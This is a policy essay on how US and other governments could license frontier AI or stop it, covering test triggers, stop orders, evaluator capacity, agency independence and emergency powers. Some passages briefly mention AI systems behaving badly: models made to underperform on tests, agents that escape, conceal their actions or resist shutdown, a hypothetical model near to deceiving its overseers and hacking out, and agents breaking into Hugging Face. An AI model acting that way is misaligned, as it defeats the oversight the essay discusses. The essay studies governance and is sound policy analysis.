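The more direct solution is to test for dangerous capabilities. In *A Moving Target*, a 2025 essay on AI policy, Leicht doubts that current tests are good enough to determine when a law applies. Companies cannot predict a vague trigger, such as the judgement of an expert panel. If the trigger is a specific test score, they can train a model to do well on the test, or make it perform badly to avoid regulation.

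Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one made them subject to the law. Capability tests would therefore work better as conditions for a licence than as the only trigger for needing one. A compute or spending threshold could oblige a company to run the tests, and the agency could then use the results in its decision. That would reduce the incentive to avoid testing, but not the incentive to manipulate the results.

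### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose a trigger based on research spending. Their sample text would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Unlike the revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act, this test would apply to a company before it sold anything.

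Proponents of regulating companies rather than individual models argue that frontier companies change much more slowly than their models, and that legislators can follow those changes more easily. The law also would not need to define what counts as a new model. A covered company would report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its systems. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions that created serious risks, whether it called them a release, an update or a new kind of training.

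The rules could also address dangers that no single model causes. A company might let a rival state steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models, each below a compute threshold, might be dangerous when they work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank manages them badly. Regulation by product is more suitable for medicines, because a drug does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

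A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Bank regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and evasion would probably be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

Small developers are a bigger problem. In the first months of 2026, the best models with public weights trailed the best closed models by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A company that spends far less than $1 billion could therefore publish a model as capable as the frontier models of a few months earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest protecting critical infrastructure against misuse, partly by using frontier models.

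The spending threshold can also become outdated, but probably in a way that is safer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. As budgets grow, a fixed $1 billion threshold would cover more companies. The regulator would have to monitor more developers than necessary, but it would still cover the largest ones.

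Changing the trigger determines whom the law covers, but not what they must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave those duties open, with options ranging from disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A licence for the whole laboratory could let a company change its methods without reapplying each time. But if the licence prescribed particular safety techniques, they would go out of date just as they would under a licence for a model.

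### Whether stop powers age more slowly

An official with a discretionary stop power doesn't need a threshold. The June 2026 directive, for example, named two Anthropic models. This is an advantage over licensing because officials can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law.

Some executive measures lack this flexibility. The AI Diffusion Framework, a Biden-era export rule that the Trump administration withdrew, used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models". A statutory stop power can contain similar thresholds, such as the $100 million test for computing costs in the AI Kill Switch Act. If the computing power needed for the same capability fell 10-fold in a year, a competitor could match a $100 million system for about $10 million and stay outside the law until someone updated the definition.

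Lists of dangers can also go out of date. The bill's covered incidents reflect the fears of July 2026, such as agents that escape, conceal their actions or resist shutdown. A model that follows its developer's instructions perfectly might speed up AI research so much that nobody can supervise the results, yet cause none of the listed incidents. The EU's power to restrict a model when "necessary and appropriate" should stay useful longer because it names no particular kind of incident.

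Under such broad wording, developers cannot tell in advance whether a finished model will lead an official to issue a stop order, whereas they can calculate its FLOP count before they pay for the training run. This uncertainty may not matter much if stop orders are rare. If they become common, developers may avoid unfamiliar methods, including safer ones, and stop orders would then produce the same lock-in as licences. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on when it would act, which it could revise without a full rulemaking.

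### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

A flexible law is useful only if a government can still enforce it. *The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of MIRI published in August 2026, examines how governments could lose the practical ability to restrain AI development, even if they later agreed they had to. He identifies fifteen developments and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

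| Difficulty of reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new training methods and greater use of run-time computing; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing such a model; releasing an AI system that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many scattered sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
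| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; weak enforcement |

These are Barnett's judgements, not measurements. He starts from the fact that training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few can run it. A limit on training therefore works only if dangerous models need large clusters that governments can monitor and every model below the limit is safe. More efficient training undermines both conditions, and training across scattered sites undermines the first.

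Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, deleting it may not be enough. Training leaves many copies on different chips, and the weights of the largest public models take up only about a terabyte, small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Barnett says nobody can yet prove to another government that every copy is gone. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could help build a more dangerous successor, so a government could face this problem before any model could cause a disaster itself.

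How long a government can wait depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^22 in four years, which one high-end chip could perform in under a year. If it improved 2-fold a year, training for the same capability would still need hundreds of those chips running for a year. Neither calculation is a forecast, especially since some efficiency gains may work only in large training runs, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

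Barnett also argues that there may be no clear warning before restraint becomes impossible, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or knows, before training a model, what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments act early by locating AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor the chips, and requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents. He also wants the United States and China to begin sharing information. None of this would halt AI development, and he expects the costs to be relatively small.

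His argument is strongest for an international halt that has to last. He acknowledges that the measures are less useful for governments willing to accept much less assurance. An American stop order against a model on its developer's servers could still remove that model from use even if thousands of untracked chips existed elsewhere, but it would not prevent someone else from building a similar one.

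Leicht is more cautious about legislation, arguing that nobody yet knows enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. But he supports transparency and stronger government capacity in the meantime, so he and Barnett agree on some of the first steps. Those steps would leave both licences and stop orders available later, without requiring Congress to guess which training method will dominate. Even chip tracking would need regular revision, though, because officials would have to watch smaller clusters as training became more efficient.

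## Staff, information and technical skill that the agency needs

Licensing and stop powers both require staff who can evaluate frontier models. A licensing agency has to review every covered model on time, while an agency with a stop power can leave most models alone as long as it finds out quickly when something goes wrong.

| Demand on the agency | Licensing system | Targeted stop power |
|---|---|---|
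| Routine work | Review every covered model and every major update | Monitor developers and investigate warnings |
| Evidence | Applicants have to supply it | Officials have to find it or require reports |
| Staff | Enough evaluators for the busiest months | A few experts on call at all hours |
| After a decision | Check that developers meet their conditions | Check that the company has stopped, and judge when it may restart |
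| Effect of a shortage | Safe models wait | Dangerous models keep running |

A stop power needs fewer people than a licensing system, but it still needs an expert on duty at all times because an incident can happen at any hour. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people. The expert on duty may have to judge a model that the agency has never tested.

### How many evaluators a licensing system needs

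A licensing agency's workload depends on how often models arrive and how long each review takes. Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 between April and early July 2026. At that pace, the two companies would release about 16 frontier models a year, so 30 is plausible for the whole industry. Suppose each review occupies one team for a month, roughly the time the June executive order allows for voluntary testing.

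The average number of models under review equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average length of a review (Little's law). Here, 2.5 models arrive each month and a review takes one month on average, so an average of 2.5 models are under review at a time. Two teams could finish only 24 of the 30 reviews needed each year, so the backlog would grow by six models annually. Three teams would be enough if models arrived evenly. Because they don't, the table uses the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and widely varying review lengths.

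| Teams | Share of models that wait for a team | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 32% | 6 days |
| 5 | 13% | Under 2 days |

With five teams, about half would have no model to review at any given time, though they could use the time to build new tests. A legislature that wants quick decisions has to fund this spare capacity, even though it will look wasteful in months when few models need review.

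The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. Five teams of ten would cost $17.5 million a year, not counting lawyers, inspectors or computing. A low compute threshold would cost much more. If it covered 100 models a year, about eight would be under review at a time, which would require more than 80 people.

### What the existing testing bodies can do

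No government has a testing body built for that job. CAISI, Britain's AISI and the European Union's AI Office come closest.

| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably a few dozen | More than 100 technical staff | About 140, with 40 working on AI safety |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 systems by the end of 2025 | Power to demand access to models since August 2026 |

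CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Other estimates are about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because they include half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan that ended that September. At IFP's cost per employee, it would take all $10 million to pay for 28 technical staff.

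The count of 40 evaluations comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that it could see what the model itself could do. If most of the 40 evaluations followed the first testing agreements of August 2024, CAISI completed about two a month, close to the 30 a year in the example. But CAISI did not have to approve or refuse anything based on those tests. A licensing review takes more work, because the agency has to be able to defend a refusal in court.

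CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026, the administration removed one director after four days, and his successor resigned within months. NIST requires CAISI's employees to be US citizens and to work mostly in person, which rules out many researchers in a field that draws people from around the world.

AISI is much better equipped than CAISI. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and it tested more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's own 2025 review. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But AISI has no legal power to order a company to do anything. The European AI Office has strong powers but is still building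 up its staff.

The European figures in the table come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* and predate the office's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that now share enforcement, one for compliance and one for the risks of advanced models. The Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the units to about 111. That is still well short of the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Recruitment has been an obstacle as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had hired some excellent researchers but still had no head of its safety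 unit and no lead scientific adviser.

Few people in Washington defend CAISI's present budget. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The president requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a basic version of the tasks the administration has already given it and $84 million to do all of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged centre, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up secure computing and hire specialists. Neither estimate includes the cost of deciding licence applications, so a licensing agency would probably need more.

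Funding for CAISI has been slow to come. Supporters of a House bill to make it permanent wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million, Transformer reports.

Skilled staff are also of little use if the officials who make the decision don't consult them. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June 2026 directive, but the results had little influence. The decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A stop power therefore needs a set procedure for sending the evaluators' findings to the official who signs the order.

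### OpenAI's plan for a test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, released on 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law that would make CAISI's tests compulsory. Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit each one for evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes.

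CAISI would not be able to block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that this gate is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to apply it. As in merger law, permission is automatic if there are too few officials to act. Khan thinks disclosure and later liability can work for most harms but not for a catastrophe, which neither can undo.

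Congress could weaken the blueprint's test without repealing it by underfunding CAISI. The blueprint sets no date for the duty to begin, so compulsory testing might never start if CAISI never got enough money. If testing did start, a later budget cut would let more models through unexamined. A developer could also help cause a missed deadline by submitting a model in a busy month or answering questions slowly. Congress could stop slow answers from using up the review time by starting the clock only when CAISI has everything it asked for.

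One part of the blueprint does give developers a reason to want the safety review finished. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer whose model went on sale after a missed deadline might lose government customers until someone tested it. That incentive is probably small for a company with hundreds of millions of private users.

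Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with either enough funding to finish every evaluation or a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary rush but would not fix a permanent shortage, because an agency that receives 30 models a year and can review only 24 will need an extension almost every time.

Khan also expects skilled people and classified facilities to be scarcer than computing power, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. AISI's finding that low-budget tests understate what agents can do makes this expectation less certain. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's July 2026 warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

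OpenAI defends leaving out the veto by arguing that no single institution should be the gatekeeper and that CAISI must earn technical credibility before it takes on more. The second point is reasonable for an agency with a few dozen people, but it is a reason to delay a veto rather than leave it out permanently. In July, Lehane (2026) complained in OpenAI's own account of its policy, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that the government was already testing models before it had finished its framework, and asked for a consistent process. By then OpenAI had held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the informal system was giving officials more control over releases than OpenAI's blueprint would.

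### Government testers, embedded evaluators or private verifiers

Congress can have government staff test models from outside, place evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, or license private verifiers.

| | Independence | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | No income from developers, but exposed to political pressure | Public money or industry fees; pay is below the industry's | Quick if the agency has spare staff and early access |
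| Embedded evaluators | May grow too close to the people they watch | Modest while there are only a few developers | Fastest, because they can follow a model during training |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually depend on the developer for income | Developers pay, but the government has to supervise | Slow at first, then easier to expand |

Private assessors make most sense when there is too much work for officials. The US government uses them in its FedRAMP programme to check the security of the many cloud services it buys. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could start sooner and companies would not pay their own examiners. Officials can also use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, which private firms would struggle to get. Khan accepts that a mix of government and private testing may be needed as the number of model versions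 and internal uses grows.

Supporters of private verifiers think the government will not hire fast enough. *What They're Saying*, the Office of Lori Trahan's collection of endorsements of the July version of the FRONTIER Act, quotes Anton Leicht calling outside evaluation a very good way to build capacity quickly "beyond exec branch scrambles". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, argues in the same collection that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than the civil service.

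But the assessment firms barely exist yet. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint asks CAISI to certify assessors and to help create their industry, which would take years. State law has produced little demand so far. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, California and New York both considered requiring outside assessment but left it voluntary. Illinois has made it compulsory, so its law may be the first real test of whether enough qualified assessors appear.

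Government testing isn't automatically independent either. CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House to ask about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move might give the evaluators more influence over decisions, but it also makes their findings easier for the president's advisers to influence.

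All three arrangements also face a hiring problem. Most experts in testing frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and many will want to go back. Khan recommends waiting periods before an evaluator may join a company, and rules that keep evaluators off cases involving a former employer. These measures protect independence but make recruitment harder.

Because there are so few developers, the best use of a small budget is probably to have government evaluators, some of them based inside the companies, assess the most dangerous abilities. Private firms could do the slower work of auditing security and internal procedures, which is closer to what auditors already know how to do.

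### Information for a stop order

Even if the law allows a stop order limited to one model, an official can use it only after learning which model to stop. During the four days in July 2026 when nobody knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, even officials with a perfect stop power would have had to halt every suspected model or none. Milder measures require even more knowledge. An official who doesn't know which tool an agent is misusing cannot cut off that tool alone, and will have to shut down the whole system or let it run.

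Even when officials know little about a situation, they can limit a broad order by having it expire after two or three days. Such an order can hold the situation steady while they find the cause, and they can then replace it with a narrower one. This only makes sense if someone can investigate during those days. Otherwise the government will extend the broad order or let it lapse without having learned anything.

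Regular reporting from developers would help, but someone has to define what they must report. As a warning, Khan cites a 2022 law in which Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, regulators still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. A vague phrase such as "dangerous model behaviour" could bring thousands of trivial reports or almost none.

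*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and users bypass a released model's safeguards to make biological weapons. For each one, the paper considers how the federal government would detect the threat, how it could respond and what it lacked.

In the first scenario, a company has a model that makes its AI research ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers and hack its way out, but the company uses it internally because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Some employees are alarmed and don't know whom in government to tell. To address this kind of gap, the study recommends that officials regularly interview developers' staff, run a hotline with experts who could recognise an AI emergency,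 and place auditors inside the companies. It also recommends a dedicated unit to forecast dangerous abilities, agree on triggers for action in advance, and run response drills.

Some of this has since happened. The government now has testing agreements with five leading developers, and experts from several agencies take part in the tests. California protects AI whistleblowers, and several states require companies to report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force is working on a channel for laboratories to warn officials.

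The response to Mythos in April 2026 suggests that preparation was still poor. IFP says the White House hastily assembled a task force, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still had no access to the model weeks after its release. The embedded auditors are still only a proposal. The government may have agreed on triggers and plans internally, but it has not published any that a developer could use to predict a stop order.

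### What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows

The 2024 study's idea of embedded auditors came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and can shut them down. The NRC is far larger than any AI testing body. In the mid-2020s it had about 2,800 employees and a budget of just under $1 billion to oversee 94 operating power reactors and many smaller users of nuclear material.

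The nuclear industry pays for nearly all of the NRC's work. Each operating reactor pays more than $5 million a year, and licence applicants generally pay for the staff's time by the hour. A similar fee could free an AI agency from the yearly fight over its budget. If five developers shared the $84 million that IFP recommends for CAISI, each would pay about $17 million, which is small compared with the cost of their chips. Flat fees would be better than hourly ones because an agency paid by the hour has less reason to finish its reviews quickly.

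The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They have free access to the site, and they move on after at most seven years so that they don't become too attached to it. Two inspectors at each of five AI companies would cost about $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate. The AI inspectors would need more technical help than nuclear inspectors do, because much of what matters in an AI company happens in code and logs, which they can't inspect by walking around the site.

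If safety requires it, the NRC can make an order effective immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. In March 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The first of the plant's two reactors did not restart until 1989. The case shows what a stop power can do when the agency knows the plant, can check a report about it and has inspectors on site to confirm that the reactors stay off.

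Critics say that the same agency has nearly stopped the industry from growing. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval. In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump blamed an excessive fear of risk and told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

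The NRC's defenders reply that reactors are rare mainly because they are expensive. By 2018 the agency had issued combined construction and operating licences for 14 new reactors, but companies completed only two of them, both at Vogtle. The first of those began commercial operation 11 years after it was licensed. Cheap natural gas, slow growth in electricity demand and construction problems caused much of the shortfall and delay.

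The reply is convincing about the reactors that got licences, but it can't account for the companies that never applied because of the expense. The NRC has since become faster. In December 2025, it finished its safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months.

Even 18 months would be far too long to review a frontier model. The NRC can take that long because a reactor design changes little during the review and the company can't build the reactor in the meantime. An AI agency would have to review each model with comparable care in about a month, and the developer might already be using its next model by the time the review was finished.

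## Political misuse, industry capture and safeguards against them

Officials who understand frontier models well can still misuse their power over them. They might stop a model because the president dislikes the company behind it, or let an established company help write licence rules that its rivals can't meet. An abusive stop order attracts attention because customers notice when a product disappears. A licensing agency can punish a developer less visibly by delaying its review, since outsiders can't tell whether the delay is due to caution, a lack of staff or a grudge.

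### Stop orders as punishment and as favour

When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the administration was already in court with the company over the Defense Department's attempt to designate it a "supply chain risk". *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The public evidence for retaliation is weak. Officials had a report of a real flaw in the safeguards, and they lifted the controls after 18 days. They also held back a model from OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Defense Department. But the government never published its reasons, so outsiders could not rule out retaliation, and other developers now have to wonder whether an unrelated dispute could lead to restrictions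 on their models.

Officials can also use control over access to favour particular organisations. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that decision themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. According to Steptoe, GPT-5.6 went first to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, with no public list and no way to apply.

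Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that organisations left off an early-access list may be less prepared for new kinds of cyberattack. The Center for American Progress gives a more partisan, hypothetical example, in which officials secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. The informal system has no rule requiring officials to disclose such a choice.

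The easiest way for a government to favour a company is to not enforce the rules against it. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. A president who can decline to enforce a law that explicitly names an app can more easily decline to use a discretionary power against an AI company he likes.

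Personal access to the president matters too. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that Trump called off the first signing of the AI executive order after David Sacks phoned him that morning, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Licensing gives some protection against this kind of favour because even a well-connected company needs formal approval, though an official could grant it too easily.

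### Licences as barriers and as leverage

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than start-ups. He doesn't doubt that Sam Altman was sincere about safety when he asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark about utilities that "regulation has often been sought because of the inconvenience of competition". He adds that a common standard makes products more alike, which leaves companies fewer ways to compete. Lyons would rely on developers' own restraint, as when Anthropic held back Mythos, and on lawsuits. Whether developers show restraint depends on which company develops a dangerous model first, and lawsuits usually follow the damage.

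Politicians have known from the start that smaller companies could struggle to comply with licensing rules. Senator Blumenthal said in 2023 that there was a way to let companies with fewer resources comply, but he didn't offer one, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). In 2026, the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This spares small developers the cost of review, but some open models are only a few months behind the frontier. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left out open-source developers when they previewed the framework.

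A large company can also try to shape a stop power. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the June order would almost certainly have failed this test. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the draft lets technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

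That complaint is partly unfair, because any written threshold for deaths has to contain a number, and Politico found that the draft's language mirrored existing California law. The draft would protect Anthropic and its rivals equally from arbitrary orders. But it would also override some state AI laws, and the companies that may have to stop are poor judges of how much danger should require them to.

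The most serious abuse of a licence would be to influence what models say. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, asks in its commentary *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* whether regulators would license a chatbot from TUSK, a conservative search company. The Center for American Progress worries about the opposite bias. It cites Trump's executive order against "woke AI" and imagines officials secretly demanding changes to a model's answers before they approve its release. A court would probably strike down an open demand, but a secret one is harder to stop because a developer that loses money every week it waits may prefer to comply quietly.

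### What the critics of 2026 want instead

The Cato Institute dislikes drug-style approval and expects that officials would use an AI version to punish companies for political reasons. But in July 2026 it argued that the White House's informal system was "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined. Cato says that under a vetting law, officials would also have to publish their reasoning and allow criticism and appeals. Under the informal system, Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato wants Congress to create a system limited to significant risks, with constitutional checks on the regulator.

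Anthropic had cooperated with the voluntary tests, so the episode doesn't support Cato's claim that companies which refuse them will probably face retaliation. It does weaken developers' reason to cooperate, which is perhaps worse. Cato's comparison is more persuasive, but Cato also complains that the FDA can impose extra reviews for political motives, which suggests that a formal process reduces abuse without ending it.

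The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion from the left but is more willing to let the president act. It accepts that Congress may need to give him a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. In return, it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to override the restriction. These protections would apply whichever law the president used, so he couldn't avoid them by turning to export controls. In October, when the framework was still secret, a follow-up by the same author, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

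Ball published *What Should Be Done* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in late June, while Fable 5 was still offline. He thought the administration was right to worry about catastrophic risks but did not know what would make a model safe enough. He therefore expected it to refuse every general release until someone wrote a standard. This prediction proved wrong within two weeks, when officials cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. His other warnings have held up better. He noted that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, so even a short delay is expensive. He also warned that if only a few approved organisations can use the best models, most of them will already be powerful, and the government will be among them.

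Ball would turn the states' transparency laws into federal law and have government-certified private auditors check whether developers follow their own safety plans. The government could require developers to get an auditor's approval, or reward those that do with protection from some lawsuits or access to federal contracts. This would reduce the opportunity for political misuse because the president's staff would no longer judge each release, but an administration could still pressure auditors by threatening to revoke their certification. Ball also thinks foreign governments might trust a private body more than an American agency.

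Ball's plan is weaker on industry capture, because the auditors would begin by enforcing standards that the developers had written. Ball calls this criticism legitimate, but replies that the leading companies know most about AI safety and that auditors could develop better common standards within a few years. He discloses that he was about to join OpenAI and is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes private auditing. These ties don't refute his argument, but they are a reason to want evidence from auditors who have refused to certify a paying client.

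### Why officials need some discretion

Limiting officials to a list of dangers protects developers only because the list leaves some dangers out. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, so officials could not use it against a model that helped someone make nerve gas. They would also have to wait until the risk was imminent, which may be too late if the model's weights are already public.

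An AI law that gives officials very little discretion could end up protecting companies less than a somewhat broader one. In a crisis, officials without a suitable power will probably stretch an unsuitable one, as they may have done with export controls in June. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled process, the response to a serious AI attack would be whatever the White House could put together under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

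One option is to let officials act on unlisted dangers under a general clause with tighter limits. For example, an order might last 30 days for a listed danger but only a week for an unlisted one, after which a judge would have to approve any extension. Officials could then respond to something unexpected, but they would soon have to explain to someone outside the executive why it was dangerous.

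### Written criteria and published reasons

Written criteria prevent officials from inventing grounds after choosing a target. They take time to apply, because someone has to show that the facts meet them. How much protection they give depends on the wording. One criterion in the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers models that pursue unintended goals, could include a great deal of ordinary bad behaviour. Anthropic's draft is tighter, but it would give an independent evaluator up to 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. That is a long time if a model is already attacking other computers, so evaluators should report such a danger as soon as they see it.

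Publishing the reasons for an order makes it harder to hide a political motive and helps other developers learn what to avoid. Writing a short statement would delay the order by only a few hours, and officials could issue the order first if that was too long. The main problem is that attackers might learn from a full explanation how to defeat a model's safeguards. Software researchers often handle a similar risk by telling the manufacturer about a flaw privately and publishing the details about 90 days later, when there has been time to fix it. An AI agency could publish a summary at once and the technical evidence after a similar delay.

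The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order but no public explanation. It would also exempt the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. This exemption is reasonable for model weights and security plans, but Congress would need to add a separate requirement that the government publish its reasons.

### Expiry dates and the record of emergency powers

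An expiry date stops a temporary order from becoming permanent through neglect. It does not slow the first order, but officials must spend time justifying an extension and might let a necessary halt lapse. American emergency law shows that who can extend an order matters more than the expiry date itself.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president has to declare an emergency and name the laws he intends to use. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) explains that the emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress does not have to approve the continuation. Congress can end an emergency, but since 1985 it has had to do so by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared at the southern border.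 Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override either veto.

As a result, emergencies can last for decades. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The oldest, which President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979, was still in force more than 46 years later, as were at least nine others from 2001 or earlier. President Bush declared one of these in August 2001 to keep export controls in force when the statute behind them was about to lapse. Congress passed a permanent export-control statute in 2018, but President Trump renewed the emergency again in August 2025.

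The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* found 48 national emergencies in force in March 2026, about half of all ever declared under the National Emergencies Act. Presidents are declaring them faster. A New York Times analysis, which The Spokesman-Review carried in August 2025, counted about seven declarations per four-year term from 1981 until Trump's second term began. The Brennan Center's list shows 11 in the first 13 months of that term. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, recalls Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

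An AI stop order would probably not last as long as this record suggests. Most of the old emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and groups, which few Americans have a strong reason to oppose. An AI developer would have lawyers, lobbyists and millions of annoyed customers on its side. The June order lasted only 18 days. A less visible restriction, such as a limit on who may use a model, could last much longer.

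### Ackerman's rule applied to a halt on training

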